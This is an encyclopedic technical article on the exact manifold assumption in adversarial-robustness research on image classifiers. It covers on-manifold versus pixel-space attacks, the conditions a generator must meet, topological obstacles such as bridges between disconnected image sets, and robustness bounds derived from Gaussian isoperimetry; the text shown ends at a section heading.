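# The exact manifold assumption in adversarial robustness

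## What the exact manifold assumption says

The exact manifold assumption is the premise that some generative model, a program that turns lists of numbers into pictures, can produce every real image and nothing else. It is used in research on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier now mislabels them. Under the assumption, every real image has a list of numbers, or code, that generates it, so an attacker can change the code instead of the pixels. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) introduced the definition in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* to compare attacks on pixels with attacks on codes under controlled conditions.

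### Images, classifiers and adversarial examples

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers, which is a single point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, called pixel space. A classifier is a function, nearly always a neural network, that takes such a point and returns a label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the example of a picture of a panda, for which the classifier returns "panda".

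The term "adversarial examples" goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too small to see could alter a network's prediction at will. An attacker has to search for such a change, because random noise of the same size does not have this effect. The true label also has to stay the same, since otherwise the classifier is not wrong to change its answer. Invisible pixel changes easily meet this condition because they cannot turn a panda into a gibbon. The condition is harder to meet when the attacker changes codes instead of pixels.

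### Why images might fill only a thin part of pixel space

*Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross et al., 2024) describes a thought experiment in which someone repeatedly sets every pixel of an image at random until a person accepts the result as a natural image. In practice that never happens, so natural images must be very sparse in pixel space. They also vary smoothly, since a slightly deformed photograph is still a photograph. A set with both properties resembles a curved sheet in a room. The sheet has no volume, and two numbers locate any point on it, although the room has three dimensions. Mathematicians call such a set a manifold, and the number of independent directions along it is its intrinsic dimension.

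The thought experiment shows that images are rare in pixel space, but rarity alone can't show that they form a thin sheet. A cube whose sides are a tenth as long as those of pixel space fills 10^−150,528 of the volume, so no random draw will ever land in it, yet it has all 150,528 dimensions. Showing that images form a thin sheet takes measurement, or success at producing images from short codes.

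A generator is a function G that turns a vector of numbers z, called the latent code, into an image G(z). Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs) are two common designs, and their codes are usually far shorter than the list of pixel values. The range of the generator is the set of all images it can output. If z is drawn at random, normally from a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, then G(z) is a random image, and its distribution is called the pushforward distribution. Unlike the range, this distribution also describes how often each kind of image appears.

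### The definition

Lin and colleagues start from the unknown distribution of real images and assume that its support is a set M of lower dimension than pixel space. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the smallest set that holds all of its probability. They then take a generator G with normally distributed codes Z and write M̄ for the support of G(Z), the approximate image manifold. The manifold information is exact when there exists a generative model G such that

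$$\mathcal{M} = \bar{\mathcal{M}}.$$

The paper introduces the low-dimensional support "without loss of generality", but the assumption is quite restrictive. It excludes photographs with independent sensor noise in every pixel, which lie near a thin sheet rather than on it. The paper is more careful with the word "manifold", explaining in a footnote that it refers to the existence of lower-dimensional representations of natural images, which may not meet the mathematical conditions. In mathematics, a manifold looks like flat space close up, with no crossings or abrupt changes of dimension. Arguments that rely on tangent directions or curvature therefore need more than the paper's definition provides.

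There is also a smaller difference between the support of G(Z) and the range of G, because a support contains all its limit points and a range may not. Suppose the generator's last step maps every pixel value into the interval between 0 and 1 with a function that approaches both ends but never reaches them. Then an image with one perfectly black pixel can belong to the support even though no code produces it, because some codes produce images arbitrarily close to it. This difference hardly matters for experiments, and Lin and colleagues ignore it when they write each image as the output of some code. From here on, M̄ and the range of G can count as the same set.

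The name "Exact Manifold Assumption" appeared a year later, with a formula that differs from the 2020 definition. Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*, a paper by several of the same researchers, fix a generator and require that

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X},\ \exists z \in Z \ \text{ such that } \ G(z) = x.$$

In Lau and colleagues' notation, 𝒳 is the whole of pixel space, including noise. Read literally, their condition holds even for the function that returns its input unchanged, which generates nothing of interest. It also holds for normalizing flows, which are generators built from invertible steps, with codes as long as the list of pixel values. That is why Lau and colleagues chose a flow. Their condition guarantees a code for every image, but it doesn't restrict the outputs to real images or make the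 image set thin. The 2020 definition does both, which is why the assumption is interesting.

### Two attacks from one starting point

If the assumption holds, an attacker can write any real image as x = G(z) and has two ways to look for an adversarial example near it. Let f be the classifier, y the true label and L the loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the true label little probability. A pixel-space attack looks for

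$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\varepsilon} L\big(f(G(z)+\delta),\,y\big),$$

where the condition on δ means that no single pixel value may move by ε or more. An on-manifold attack looks for

$$\max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty<\eta} L\big(f(G(z+\lambda)),\,y\big),$$

with the same kind of limit η on every entry of the code. Set δ and λ to zero and both expressions give the loss at the same picture, x itself. The pixel-space attack may then leave the manifold, and the on-manifold attack cannot.

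The usual way to search is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test. The algorithm computes, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss, then moves every pixel a small step α in the harmful direction. If the picture has now left the permitted neighbourhood S of the original, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest permitted point, and the cycle repeats:

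$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here θ is the classifier's weights and Π is the step back into the neighbourhood. An on-manifold attack follows the same procedure but changes the code instead of the pixels, so it computes gradients through the generator as well as the classifier. The search can miss the point with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted the pixel attack from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. This suggests that gradient methods seldom miss a point with much higher loss, though the researchers did not claim to have ruled that out.

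Each attack has a matching defence, which is to train the classifier on the examples that the attack finds. Standard adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(G(z_i)+\delta),\,y_i\big),$$

and on-manifold adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty<\eta} L\big(f_\theta(G(z_i+\lambda)),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner maximization searches for the most damaging permitted version of each training image, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights so that the model labels even this version correctly. Standard adversarial training needs no generator, since G(zᵢ) is the training image xᵢ. Writing it with G shows that the two problems differ formally only in where the perturbation is applied.

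Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) had already used both on-manifold versions before the definition appeared, in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They saw that even a perfect generator can smoothly turn a handwritten 5 into a 6 through images that are all real, with the true label changing somewhere along the way. Their definition of an on-manifold adversarial example therefore requires that the original label y remain the most probable one under the true data distribution. Nobody can check that directly on photographs, so they approximated it by training a separate generator for each class, so that the codes for 5s should produce only 5s. An exact manifold guarantees that the attacked picture is a real image, but its true label may still have changed.

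The assumption also doesn't determine what η means. A pixel limit of 4/255 means fewer than four brightness steps out of 255, but a code limit of 0.02 has no such plain meaning. If a generator G satisfies the assumption, so does G₂(z) = G(2z), because the two have the same range. Yet an attack with η = 0.02 through G₂ reaches as far as one with η = 0.04 through G. Even within a single generator, a step of the same size can change the picture a lot from one code and hardly at all from another, and *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) warns that distances between codes do not reflect distances along the manifold. So a measurement of on-manifold robustness applies only to one generator with one coordinate system, even when the manifold is exact.

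### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Papers in this area often state that "images lie on a manifold" but then rely on a stronger assumption. Four separate claims are involved, and different uses of the assumption require different ones.

| Claim | Content | What needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness | Images lie close to some low-dimensional set | Splitting a perturbation into a part along the set and a part away from it |
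| Coverage | Every real image has a code: M lies inside the range of G | Writing x = G(z), so that both attacks start at the real image |
| Equal sets | The range of G is M (the exact manifold assumption) | Treating whatever an on-manifold attack finds as a real image |
| Equal distributions | The pushforward distribution is the distribution of real images | Statements about how likely a random image is to lie close to an error |

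A fair amount of work only needs pictures to lie near the image set. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) approximates this set with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and restores them. It then treats the set as flat around each test image and measures how much of an adversarial perturbation points along it. The method still works if a picture is slightly off the set. Sensor noise is not an objection to this method either, though it is an objection to all the other rows of the table if the codes are short.

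A decoder's outputs can include every image in M and still include points outside M. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder that restores every real image perfectly. Its encoder may use only part of the space of codes, in which case the decoder is never trained on the rest. A code from the unused part can decode to something that is not an image. An on-manifold attack starts from the codes of known images and moves in whichever direction does the most damage, so it could readily reach such a code and leave M.

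Even if a generator's range equals the data manifold, its distribution can differ from the data's. A generator that can produce every picture of a cat or a dog, but produces cats 99 times in 100, has the right range and badly wrong frequencies. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (2022) describes something like this in practice, where models recover the manifold but not the distribution on it. The frequencies don't matter for an attack on one given photograph, but they do matter for theorems about average robustness, such as the limits that Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi proved in 2018 for images drawn from a generator.

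*OMG-ATTACK* (2023) defines the manifold of a class without using a generator, as the set of all pictures that a perfect classifier would assign to that class. A perfect classifier would still label a panda with invisible noise as a panda, so ordinary pixel-space adversarial examples are on the manifold under this definition. Under the definition of Lin and colleagues, most of them would presumably be off it. Whether adversarial examples "leave the manifold" therefore depends partly on which definition is used.

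### Why researchers wanted exactness

In practice nobody knows M, so researchers train a generator and use its range instead. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), which is typical of current methods, encodes a photograph with the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion, changes the code and decodes the result. Such an attack can succeed even if the generator's range doesn't exactly match M, but the mismatch causes problems in interpreting the result.

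Suppose that a classifier labels a photograph x correctly but mislabels G(z + λ), where z is the code whose output comes closest to x. The classifier may have a real weakness on images near x. But G(z) may be a blurred copy of x that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack, or G(z + λ) may lie outside the set of real images, which would make the mistake an ordinary off-manifold error. With a trained generator, any of these three explanations is possible, but the exact manifold assumption rules out the last two. Lin and colleagues raise the same problem in terms of distributions, arguing that the shift between M and M̄ is hard to quantify and that evaluations on approximate manifolds are inconclusive.

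Lau and colleagues tried to measure how much the mismatch matters. They ran the same adversarial training procedure on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, once with a GAN, which reproduces the photographs only roughly, and once with a flow, which reproduces them perfectly. Accuracy on unaltered test photographs was 76.4% with the GAN and 82.8% with the flow. Under a 20-step pixel-space attack, it was 47.0% with the GAN and 53.2% with the flow. They credit the exact reconstruction, which probably explains much of the gap, since a classifier trained on poor copies is still tested on real photographs. But the flow also has as many code entries as there are pixel values, so switching to it changed the kind of perturbation as well as the quality of the copies.

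The cleaner remedy is to use data that the generator can produce exactly. Stutz and colleagues generated images of letters with a program whose parameters they knew, and Lin and colleagues replaced photographs with the closest outputs of a trained GAN. In both cases the assumption holds because the experimenters made the images to satisfy it, which leaves open whether any generator could satisfy it for real photographs.

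## What the assumption demands of a generator

The 2020 definition requires only that some generator exist whose outputs have the same support as real images. If any function from codes to images counts as a generator, this requirement is always met. The assumption becomes a claim about images only when researchers add conditions on the generator, and papers often leave several of these conditions unstated.

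### A generator always exists

The construction is easiest to see for single numbers. For any probability distribution on the line, let F(t) be the probability that a draw is at most t. Given u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the generator returns the smallest t for which F(t) is at least u. This number is at most s exactly when u is at most F(s), which happens with probability F(s), so it follows the chosen distribution. A Gaussian code z can supply u through u = Φ(z), where Φ is the function F for the Gaussian.

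Images need one more step, which is to turn a whole picture into a single number and back. nLab's *Polish space*, an entry in a wiki for mathematicians, gives the classification that makes this possible: up to a measurable bijection, there is only one space of this kind with as many points as the line. A measurable bijection pairs the points of two spaces one to one so that probabilities carry over, though it may send neighbours far apart. Interleaving digits comes close to being one, since it packs 0.135… and 0.246… into 0.123456…. Call the bijection b, and let F now describe the number b(x) for a random real image x. Then

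$$G(z) = b^{-1}\big(F^{-1}(\Phi(z))\big)$$

has exactly the distribution of real images, where F⁻¹ stands for the smallest-t rule. Vandikas (2026), in *Randomization Lemma*, a question to users of the proof assistant Lean, states the general fact for codes drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The supports agree because the distributions agree, so M = M̄, with a code of one number. The range may still miss some images or include some impossible ones, but changing G on a set of codes with probability zero repairs both faults.

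Nobody could attack a classifier through this G, because there is no useful gradient to follow. If b interleaves the digits of 150,528 pixel values, a typical step of a thousandth in the packed number changes the leading digit of about nine in ten pixel values, which turns the picture into static.

So the content of the assumption lies in what else the generator has to satisfy. Work on adversarial examples relies on six conditions:

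- every real image has a code;
- every code gives a real image;
- the code is much shorter than the list of pixel values;
- the generator is continuous, and not too steep;
- a search can recover an image's code, and small errors in the image cause only small errors in the code;
- the true label stays the same within the radius η.

### Coverage and surplus outputs

If a real image x has no code, an on-manifold attack has to start from some other picture. One can at least check coverage image by image, by searching for the code and measuring how far G(z) is from x. (Measured errors for real photographs come later.)

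Surplus outputs are harder to detect. Encoding a picture, decoding it and comparing the result with the original is not a reliable test of whether the picture belongs to M, because, as Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out, an autoencoder can also restore some pictures outside M perfectly. The test is even weaker for the outputs of an attack. The picture G(z + λ) has a code by construction, so a search for its code can succeed with zero error whether or not the picture is real.

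In practice, coverage trades off against avoiding surplus outputs. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a generator that can output everything has perfect coverage and one that outputs only a single real photograph has no surplus.

### Short codes and the problem of noise

If a code can have as many numbers as the image has pixel values, the identity function counts as a generator, and an on-manifold attack is the same as a pixel-space attack.

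A continuous generator's range can have more dimensions than its code. In 1890 Peano described a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square, so a generator with a one-number code can fill two dimensions. If G never stretches a small step in the code by more than some fixed factor, its range has at most as many dimensions as its code. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition on any bounded region of codes.

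Thinness is also what makes noise a problem. Consider a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, which has 196,608 values between 0 and 1, and a camera that adds independent noise to each value with a standard deviation of one grey level, or 1/255. The noise then has a typical length of

$$\frac{\sqrt{196{,}608}}{255} \approx 1.74.$$

The largest perturbation allowed in a pixel-space attack with ε = 4/255 moves every value by four levels and has length 6.96. Noise that hardly anyone would notice is a quarter as long. Rounding adds further error, typically about 0.50 in length, even in a noiseless camera that stores whole grey levels.

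Independent noise of equal strength spreads its energy, meaning its squared length, evenly over all 196,608 dimensions on average. A generator whose range is a flat set with 7,168 dimensions could therefore reproduce only about 3.6% of that energy. The generator's closest match would still be 1.71 from the noisy picture, compared with 1.74 if it ignored the noise. A curved range could reproduce more, but only by bending sharply enough to pass close to a great many noise patterns, and that makes codes much harder to find reliably.

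One reply is to treat the noise as part of the image. If the noise is Gaussian, its density is positive everywhere, so the support M becomes all of pixel space and every adversarial example lies on the manifold. If the noise is bounded, M becomes a sheet with some thickness, which has as many dimensions as pixel space and contains small perturbations in every direction. The other reply is to define M as the set of noise-free pictures. A generator with short codes might match that set exactly, but the photographs in the test set would then lie outside M, and the assumption would no longer give them codes.

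### A circle, and what a code radius means

The conditions are easier to examine on a toy manifold. Let the "images" be the points of a circle of radius 1, and let

$$g(z) = (\cos 2\pi z,\ \sin 2\pi z).$$

This generator is smooth, covers the circle, outputs nothing else, and takes only one number as input, although the points have two coordinates. But the codes are not unique, because z, z + 1 and z + 2 all give the same point.

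A step in the code moves the point 2π times as far along the circle, so an attack with radius η reaches an arc of length 2πη on either side of the starting point. For η = 0.02 each arc is about 0.126 long, and for η = 0.5 the attack can reach the whole circle. With a real generator, a small step λ changes the image by roughly Jλ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of G at the starting code.

Repeated codes cause no problem here because the speed is the same at each of them. If the angle is 2πz² instead, the speed can differ between codes for the same point. The codes z = 1 and z = 2 still give the same point, but an attack with η = 0.01 reaches 0.126 along the circle from the first code and 0.252 from the second. The measured robustness of an image can therefore depend on which of its codes the search returns, even when the generator is fixed.

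Repeated codes are also a problem for encoders, the networks that return a code for a given image. As a point moves once around the circle, its code under g rises from 0 to 1, but the point ends where it started. An encoder that returns one code for each point must therefore jump somewhere, so a continuous network can't return a correct code for every point on the circle.

If a continuous generator outputs exactly M when given all possible lists of d numbers, and a continuous encoder returns a correct code for every image in M, then M can't have a hole like the one in a circle. The encoder turns any closed loop of images in M into a loop of codes, which can be shrunk to a single point along straight lines. Decoding each stage produces only real images, so the original loop also shrinks to a point without leaving M. Pictures of one printed letter R at every angle form a loop that can't shrink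 this way unless some other kind of real image fills the gap.

Longer codes don't remove the problem. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note that d numbers cannot give every point on a d-dimensional sphere a distinct code that varies continuously, but that 2d + 1 numbers are enough for any d-dimensional manifold. Two suffice for the circle, since each point can serve as its own code. But a continuous decoder must also produce outputs for codes inside the circle, and by the shrinking argument some of those outputs must be off the manifold. The survey adds that holes or separate parts in M make any decoder that tries to match M numerically unstable. For holes this seems too strong if several codes may produce the same point, because g matches the circle exactly and its speed never exceeds 2π.

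Having unique codes is still not enough for stable inversion. Imagine real images on a line in the plane, and an invertible generator that squeezes a two-dimensional Gaussian onto that line:

$$G(z_1, z_2) = (z_1,\ 10^{-6} z_2).$$

Nearly all its outputs lie within a few millionths of the line, and every point in the plane has exactly one code. But if a point moves off the line by half a grey level, about 0.002, its second code entry becomes about 1,960, while a Gaussian draw is almost always between −4 and 4. Normalizing flows have a similar problem. As a flow's outputs approach a thin set, the flow or its inverse has to stretch space by an amount that grows without limit. The survey cites a 2021 finding by Behrmann and colleagues that trained flows are numerically non-invertible, meaning that a computer may be unable to use the inverse even though there is a formula for it.

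### Two arcs and the bridge between them

Now we keep only two arcs of the circle, the points within 60 degrees of (1, 0) and those within 60 degrees of (−1, 0). The horizontal coordinate is at least ½ on the right arc and at most −½ on the left.

If a continuous generator covers both arcs, one code gives a point on the right arc and another gives a point on the left. Along the straight line between these codes, the output's horizontal coordinate changes continuously from at least ½ to at most −½, so it is 0 somewhere on that line, and no point of M has that coordinate. The generator must therefore output points that connect the arcs but lie outside M.

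If a continuous generator produces images in two separate regions of image space, it also produces images that connect them. With Gaussian codes, these connecting images are in the support of the outputs as well as in the range, because every region of code space has some probability. So if the set of real images has two or more separate pieces, no continuous generator with Gaussian codes satisfies the exact manifold assumption. Whether it does have separate pieces has to be measured. Stored image files, with 256 levels per value, allow only finitely many images of a given size. These images are isolated points, so a continuous generator that produced only such images could produce only one. The assumption therefore has to be about images before rounding.

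The bridge can be very improbable. A generator could cross it while z moves from −0.001 to 0.001, an interval that contains a Gaussian code only about 0.08% of the time, so random samples would rarely land on the bridge. Because the gap is at least 1 wide, the output would have to move an average of at least 500 units per unit of z during the crossing. The low probability gives little protection against an attacker who searches for the highest loss. An attacker who starts at z = 0.005 with η = 0.01 can reach the whole bridge, and has good reason to search there because the classifier was not trained on pictures of that kind.

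Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, tried to prove a stronger result about probable outputs. They studied the Invert-and-Classify defence, which replaces each input with the closest output of a generator before classifying it. Their theorem compares the high-density regions of the data and of the generator's outputs, where a high-density region is the set of points with density at least some threshold λ. They assume that the classes lie on separate manifolds and that the data carry some noise. If the classes are far enough apart relative to the noise, there is a threshold at which the data's high-density region contains all the manifolds without joining any two of them. The theorem states that if the generator is continuous and its codes come from a mixture of fewer Gaussians than there are manifolds, the high-density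 region of its outputs has a different number of pieces from that of the data. As a corollary, the generator gives high density to some point where the data have low density.

The proof has a gap. It takes the high-density region of the outputs to be the image, under G, of the high-density region of the codes. The density of an output also depends on how much G stretches space there, as a formula in the same paper shows:

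$$p_X(x) = p_Z(z)\left|\det \frac{\partial G}{\partial z}\right|^{-1}.$$

A generator can make the bridge between two peaks arbitrarily improbable by stretching enough between them. In one dimension, let F be the cumulative distribution function of a density that has two peaks and is positive everywhere, as it would be for noisy data, and let Φ be that of a standard Gaussian. Then F⁻¹(Φ(z)) is continuous and maps a single Gaussian to exactly that two-peaked density. The theorem therefore can't hold as stated, but the weaker claim that a bridge exists somewhere in the generator's range still holds.

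Experiments by Jang and colleagues show that trained networks, which can stretch space only by a limited amount, produce fairly probable bridges between separate pieces of the data. They trained flows on points in the plane arranged as two interlocking moons, three spirals or two concentric circles. Flows with one Gaussian fewer than the number of classes joined pieces that should have been separate. When there was one Gaussian per class, each trained on its own class, the pieces were mostly separate.

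They then moved points a distance of 0.2 off the manifold and used Invert-and-Classify to bring them back. With the first kind of flow, the points ended up at an average distance from the originals of 0.647 for the moons, 1.523 for the spirals and 0.699 for the circles, more than three times the size of the perturbation. With one Gaussian per class, the averages fell to 0.148, 0.443 and 0.180. Bridges explain only part of this difference, because the improved version also started a separate search from each class, and a search that starts on the wrong moon can get stuck there.

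### Ways around the bridge

The simplest remedy is to give up continuity. A generator that outputs the right arc for negative z and the left arc for positive z matches M exactly. Its gradients don't reflect the jump at zero, so a gradient attack can cross the jump only by chance. If the arcs have different labels, crossing it also changes the true label.

Another option is to train a separate generator for each class, as Stutz and colleagues did. This amounts to adding the class to the code as an entry that the attacker is not allowed to change. It removes bridges between classes, but if a class consists of several disconnected pieces, its generator still needs a bridge between them.

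One can also split the code space into regions with nothing in between. The mixture of Gaussians that Jang and colleagues used only approximates this, because each Gaussian has some density everywhere and codes between the peaks still produce pictures. The arrangement of the Gaussians also matters. When the two Gaussians were side by side, instead of one above the other like the moons, the trained flow connected the two moons even with one Gaussian per class. For the concentric circles, the flow produced the right number of pieces, but each was a broken ring, because an invertible continuous map can't turn a solid blob of codes into a closed loop.

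A generator can produce separate pieces only if its latent codes come from bounded regions and the attack is confined to those regions. The designer also has to know how many pieces there are, and nobody knows this for photographs.

### Keeping the true label fixed

Stutz and colleagues require the true label to survive the attack. For an image x with label y, their on-manifold adversarial example is a changed version x̃ such that

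$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad\text{but}\quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for every } y' \neq y.$$

The probabilities p come from the true distribution of the data and have nothing to do with the classifier's confidence.

On the full circle, let the upper half be class A and the lower half class B. The point at z = 0.25 is at the top, and no attack with η below 0.25 can change its true label. A point at z = 0.01 also belongs to A, but an attack with η = 0.02 can move it to z = −0.01, where the true label is B. An evaluation that counts a classifier as failing when it predicts B there penalizes a correct prediction, and on-manifold adversarial training with the same η trains the classifier on a wrong label. Stutz and colleagues reject a well-known argument by Tsipras and colleagues that robustness and accuracy must conflict, because the attacker in that argument can change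 the true label.

A single radius η works for every image only if it is smaller than every code's distance to the nearest class border. For images close to a border, that leaves almost no room for an attack.

A separate generator for each class helps, but at best it guarantees that x̃ is a possible member of class y, which is slightly weaker than the definition requires. If 5s and 6s are equally frequent and an ambiguous scrawl is ten times as common among 6s as among 5s, its probability of being a 5 is only 1 in 11. A perfect generator of 5s may still output it, and the attack would then count a classifier's answer of "6" as an error. The guarantee is as strong as the definition only when the classes don't overlap.

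### How the families of generators compare

No common type of generator meets all the conditions by design. The table compares them as idealized models.

| Generator | Length of code | Coverage | Surplus outputs | Recovering a code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | Usually short | Nothing in the design ensures it | Bridges, if M is in pieces | By search |
| VAE, using the decoder without its noise | Usually short | Perfect in a theoretical limit | Outputs of codes that no real image uses | By encoder, approximately |
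| Normalizing flow | One entry per pixel value | Perfect, for any picture at all | Everything outside M | By formula, possibly unstable |
| Diffusion model, deterministic version | One entry per pixel value | No general proof | A trace of noise, if the process stops early | By running the process backwards |
| Latent diffusion model, through its decoder | Short | Only as good as the autoencoder | Outputs of codes that no real image uses | By encoder, approximately |

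GANs have the right kind of range, a thin set controlled by a short code, but the way they learn it is a weakness. A GAN trains its generator against a second network that tries to tell real images from generated ones. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues explain that in the original version, with an ideal second network, the training signal vanishes when the generator's outputs and the real images don't overlap. Two thin sets in a high-dimensional space can easily fail to overlap. GANs also don't normally come with an encoder, so an attacker has to search for the code of a given photograph and accept the best match.

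A VAE adds Gaussian noise to its decoder's output, so its support as a probability model is all of pixel space. On-manifold attacks use only the decoder. The survey reports a proof by Dai and Wipf that, as the assumed noise shrinks to zero, an ideal VAE restores every image in M perfectly and uses only as many code entries as M has dimensions. The unused entries take random values that carry no information about the image, so in that limit an attacker who changed them would use up part of the radius η without changing the decoded image. The proof requires M to have the same shape as an ordinary flat space, up to smooth bending, which excludes both the circle and the two arcs.

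Flows satisfy coverage trivially, because their range includes every image. This caused a problem for Jang and colleagues when they used a flow in Invert-and-Classify, since the flow's closest output to any image, even an adversarial one, is the image itself. They had to add a penalty for improbable codes. With such a penalty, the density of the codes separates real images from the rest, and the range of the generator no longer does.

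Diffusion models come closest to the 2020 definition in theory. They start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps, each following an estimate of the direction toward more probable pictures. The survey describes a result by Pidstrigach that if the error in that estimate stays below a fixed bound and the steps are infinitely fine, the outputs have exactly the same support as the data, so M = M̄ even for an imperfectly trained network. But the result applies to a sampler that adds fresh random noise at every step, so the same starting noise leads to different pictures. The starting noise therefore can't serve as a code unless one also records all the later noise, which makes the code many times longer than the picture.

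A deterministic version of the process assigns one picture to each starting noise, which has as many entries as the picture has pixel values. But according to the survey, landing a point exactly on a set as thin as the manifold requires the correction to become infinitely strong near the end of the process, and the equation that defines the path may then lack a unique solution. Practitioners often stop just before the end, which leaves the outputs near M but not on it.

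Latent diffusion models combine an autoencoder with a diffusion model that learns which codes real images use. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues encoded images of 3,072 values as 256 numbers, and the corrections near the end of the process were much better behaved than in pixel space. They also observe that an autoencoder with perfect reconstructions determines M if one knows which codes real images use, because decoding exactly those codes gives M. The diffusion model estimates that set of codes. An on-manifold attack that uses only the decoder bypasses the diffusion model, so it isn't restricted to those codes.

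## What follows for robustness if images come from a generator

If a smooth generator with Gaussian codes produces all images, no classifier can be robust beyond a certain distance. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved this and calculated the distance in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. Their result requires that M = M̄, that the pushforward distribution equals the distribution of real images, and that the generator is not too steep.

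### Two distances and a limit on steepness

Fawzi and colleagues measure robustness by the shortest change that makes a classifier f answer differently. For an image x = G(z), they define in-distribution and unconstrained robustness:

$$r_{\text{in}}(x)=\min_{\lambda}\|G(z+\lambda)-x\| \quad\text{such that}\quad f(G(z+\lambda))\neq f(x),$$

$$r_{\text{unc}}(x)=\min_{\delta}\|\delta\| \quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq f(x).$$

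In-distribution robustness is the distance from an image to the nearest generator output that the classifier labels differently. Unconstrained robustness allows any change of pixels, so it is never larger than in-distribution robustness. Both are distances between images, so rescaling the generator's latent codes doesn't change them.

Neither definition mentions the true label. If f is a perfect classifier and the nearest image it classifies differently belongs to another class, that image still counts. The theorem therefore limits how far images can be from a change in f's classification, and such a change isn't always an error.

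Smoothness means that nearby codes give nearby pictures. A modulus of continuity is an increasing function ω such that, for every pair of codes,

$$\|G(z)-G(z')\|\le\omega(\|z-z'\|_2).$$

In the simplest case ω(t) = Lt, where L is the Lipschitz constant, so a code step of length 1 changes the picture by at most L. Fawzi and colleagues also allow ω to be positive at zero, so that a generator may jump between separate pieces. But if it jumps a distance J, then ω is at least J everywhere, and the theorem gives no information about changes shorter than J.

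### From the Gaussian to the bound

The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a result from the 1970s. It bounds how much probability any set A of codes gains when we add every code within distance t of A. Among sets with the same initial probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least. So if A has probability Φ(a), the enlarged set has probability at least Φ(a + t).

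If a set has probability one half, then a = 0, and the points within distance 2 of it have probability at least Φ(2), or 97.7%. This bound holds in any number of dimensions. In 512 dimensions a typical code has length 22.6, so nearly all codes are within a relatively short step of any such set.

Now take one class i, and let A be the codes whose pictures f puts in any other class. Choose aᵢ so that A has probability Φ(aᵢ), and enlarge A by ε/L. The result has probability at least Φ(aᵢ + ε/L). Removing A leaves the codes of class i that lie within ε/L of another class. From each of these, a step of at most ε/L changes the answer, and it changes the picture by at most ε. Each image belongs to only one class, so the shares add up:

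$$\Pr\big(r_{\text{in}}(x)\le\varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\Phi\big(a_i+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{L}\big)-\Phi(a_i)\Big].$$

If no class holds more than half of the images, Fawzi and colleagues simplify the right-hand side to

$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\varepsilon^2/(2L^2)}.$$

At ε = 2L this equals 0.83, so a change of length 2L can alter the answer on at least 83% of images. This simplified bound is much weaker than the full formula, which gives 2(Φ(2) − Φ(0)), about 95%, for two equal classes. That is the formula's lowest value when no class holds more than half of the images. Ten equal classes give 99.5%. The guarantee weakens when one class dominates, dropping to 37% of images if that class holds 99% of them.

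The 95% figure is exact when a plane in latent space separates two equal classes and the generator stretches every distance by exactly L. Flat boundaries are the best case for a classifier. Fawzi and colleagues contrast them with a checkerboard that divides latent space into unit cubes of alternating class. By their formula, in 100 dimensions, a step of 0.05 in latent space is enough to change the class of at least 99.4% of codes, compared with 4% for a flat boundary.

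If the attack limits the change in the code rather than in the picture, the argument needs no smoothness assumption, because it stays in latent space. When no class has probability above one half, a code step of length 2 is enough to change the answer for at least 95% of codes, whatever the generator. But the on-manifold attack defined earlier limits each code entry separately, so its success also depends on the direction of the decision boundary. With two equally likely classes, 512 entries and a limit of 0.02 on each entry, the attack can change the answer for 1.6% of codes if a single entry decides the class, and for 35% if all entries count equally.

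### How long is 2L?

Fawzi and colleagues rescale the data so that pictures have the same average length as codes, which is between √(d − 1) and √d for d latent dimensions. With L = 1 and d = 512, a change of length 2L is about 9% of a typical picture's length.

In a picture whose pixel values have a root mean square of one half, a 9% change spread evenly moves every value by about 11 of 255 brightness steps, more than a typical pixel-space attack allows. The same change concentrated in one place can black out a 20 by 20 pixel square in a uniformly grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

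The value L = 1 is an illustration, not a measurement. For the circle in the previous section, which also appears in Fawzi and colleagues' paper, L is 2π. This makes 2L about 12.6, but no two points on the circle are more than 2 apart, so the theorem doesn't limit robustness there.

### Changes that leave the manifold

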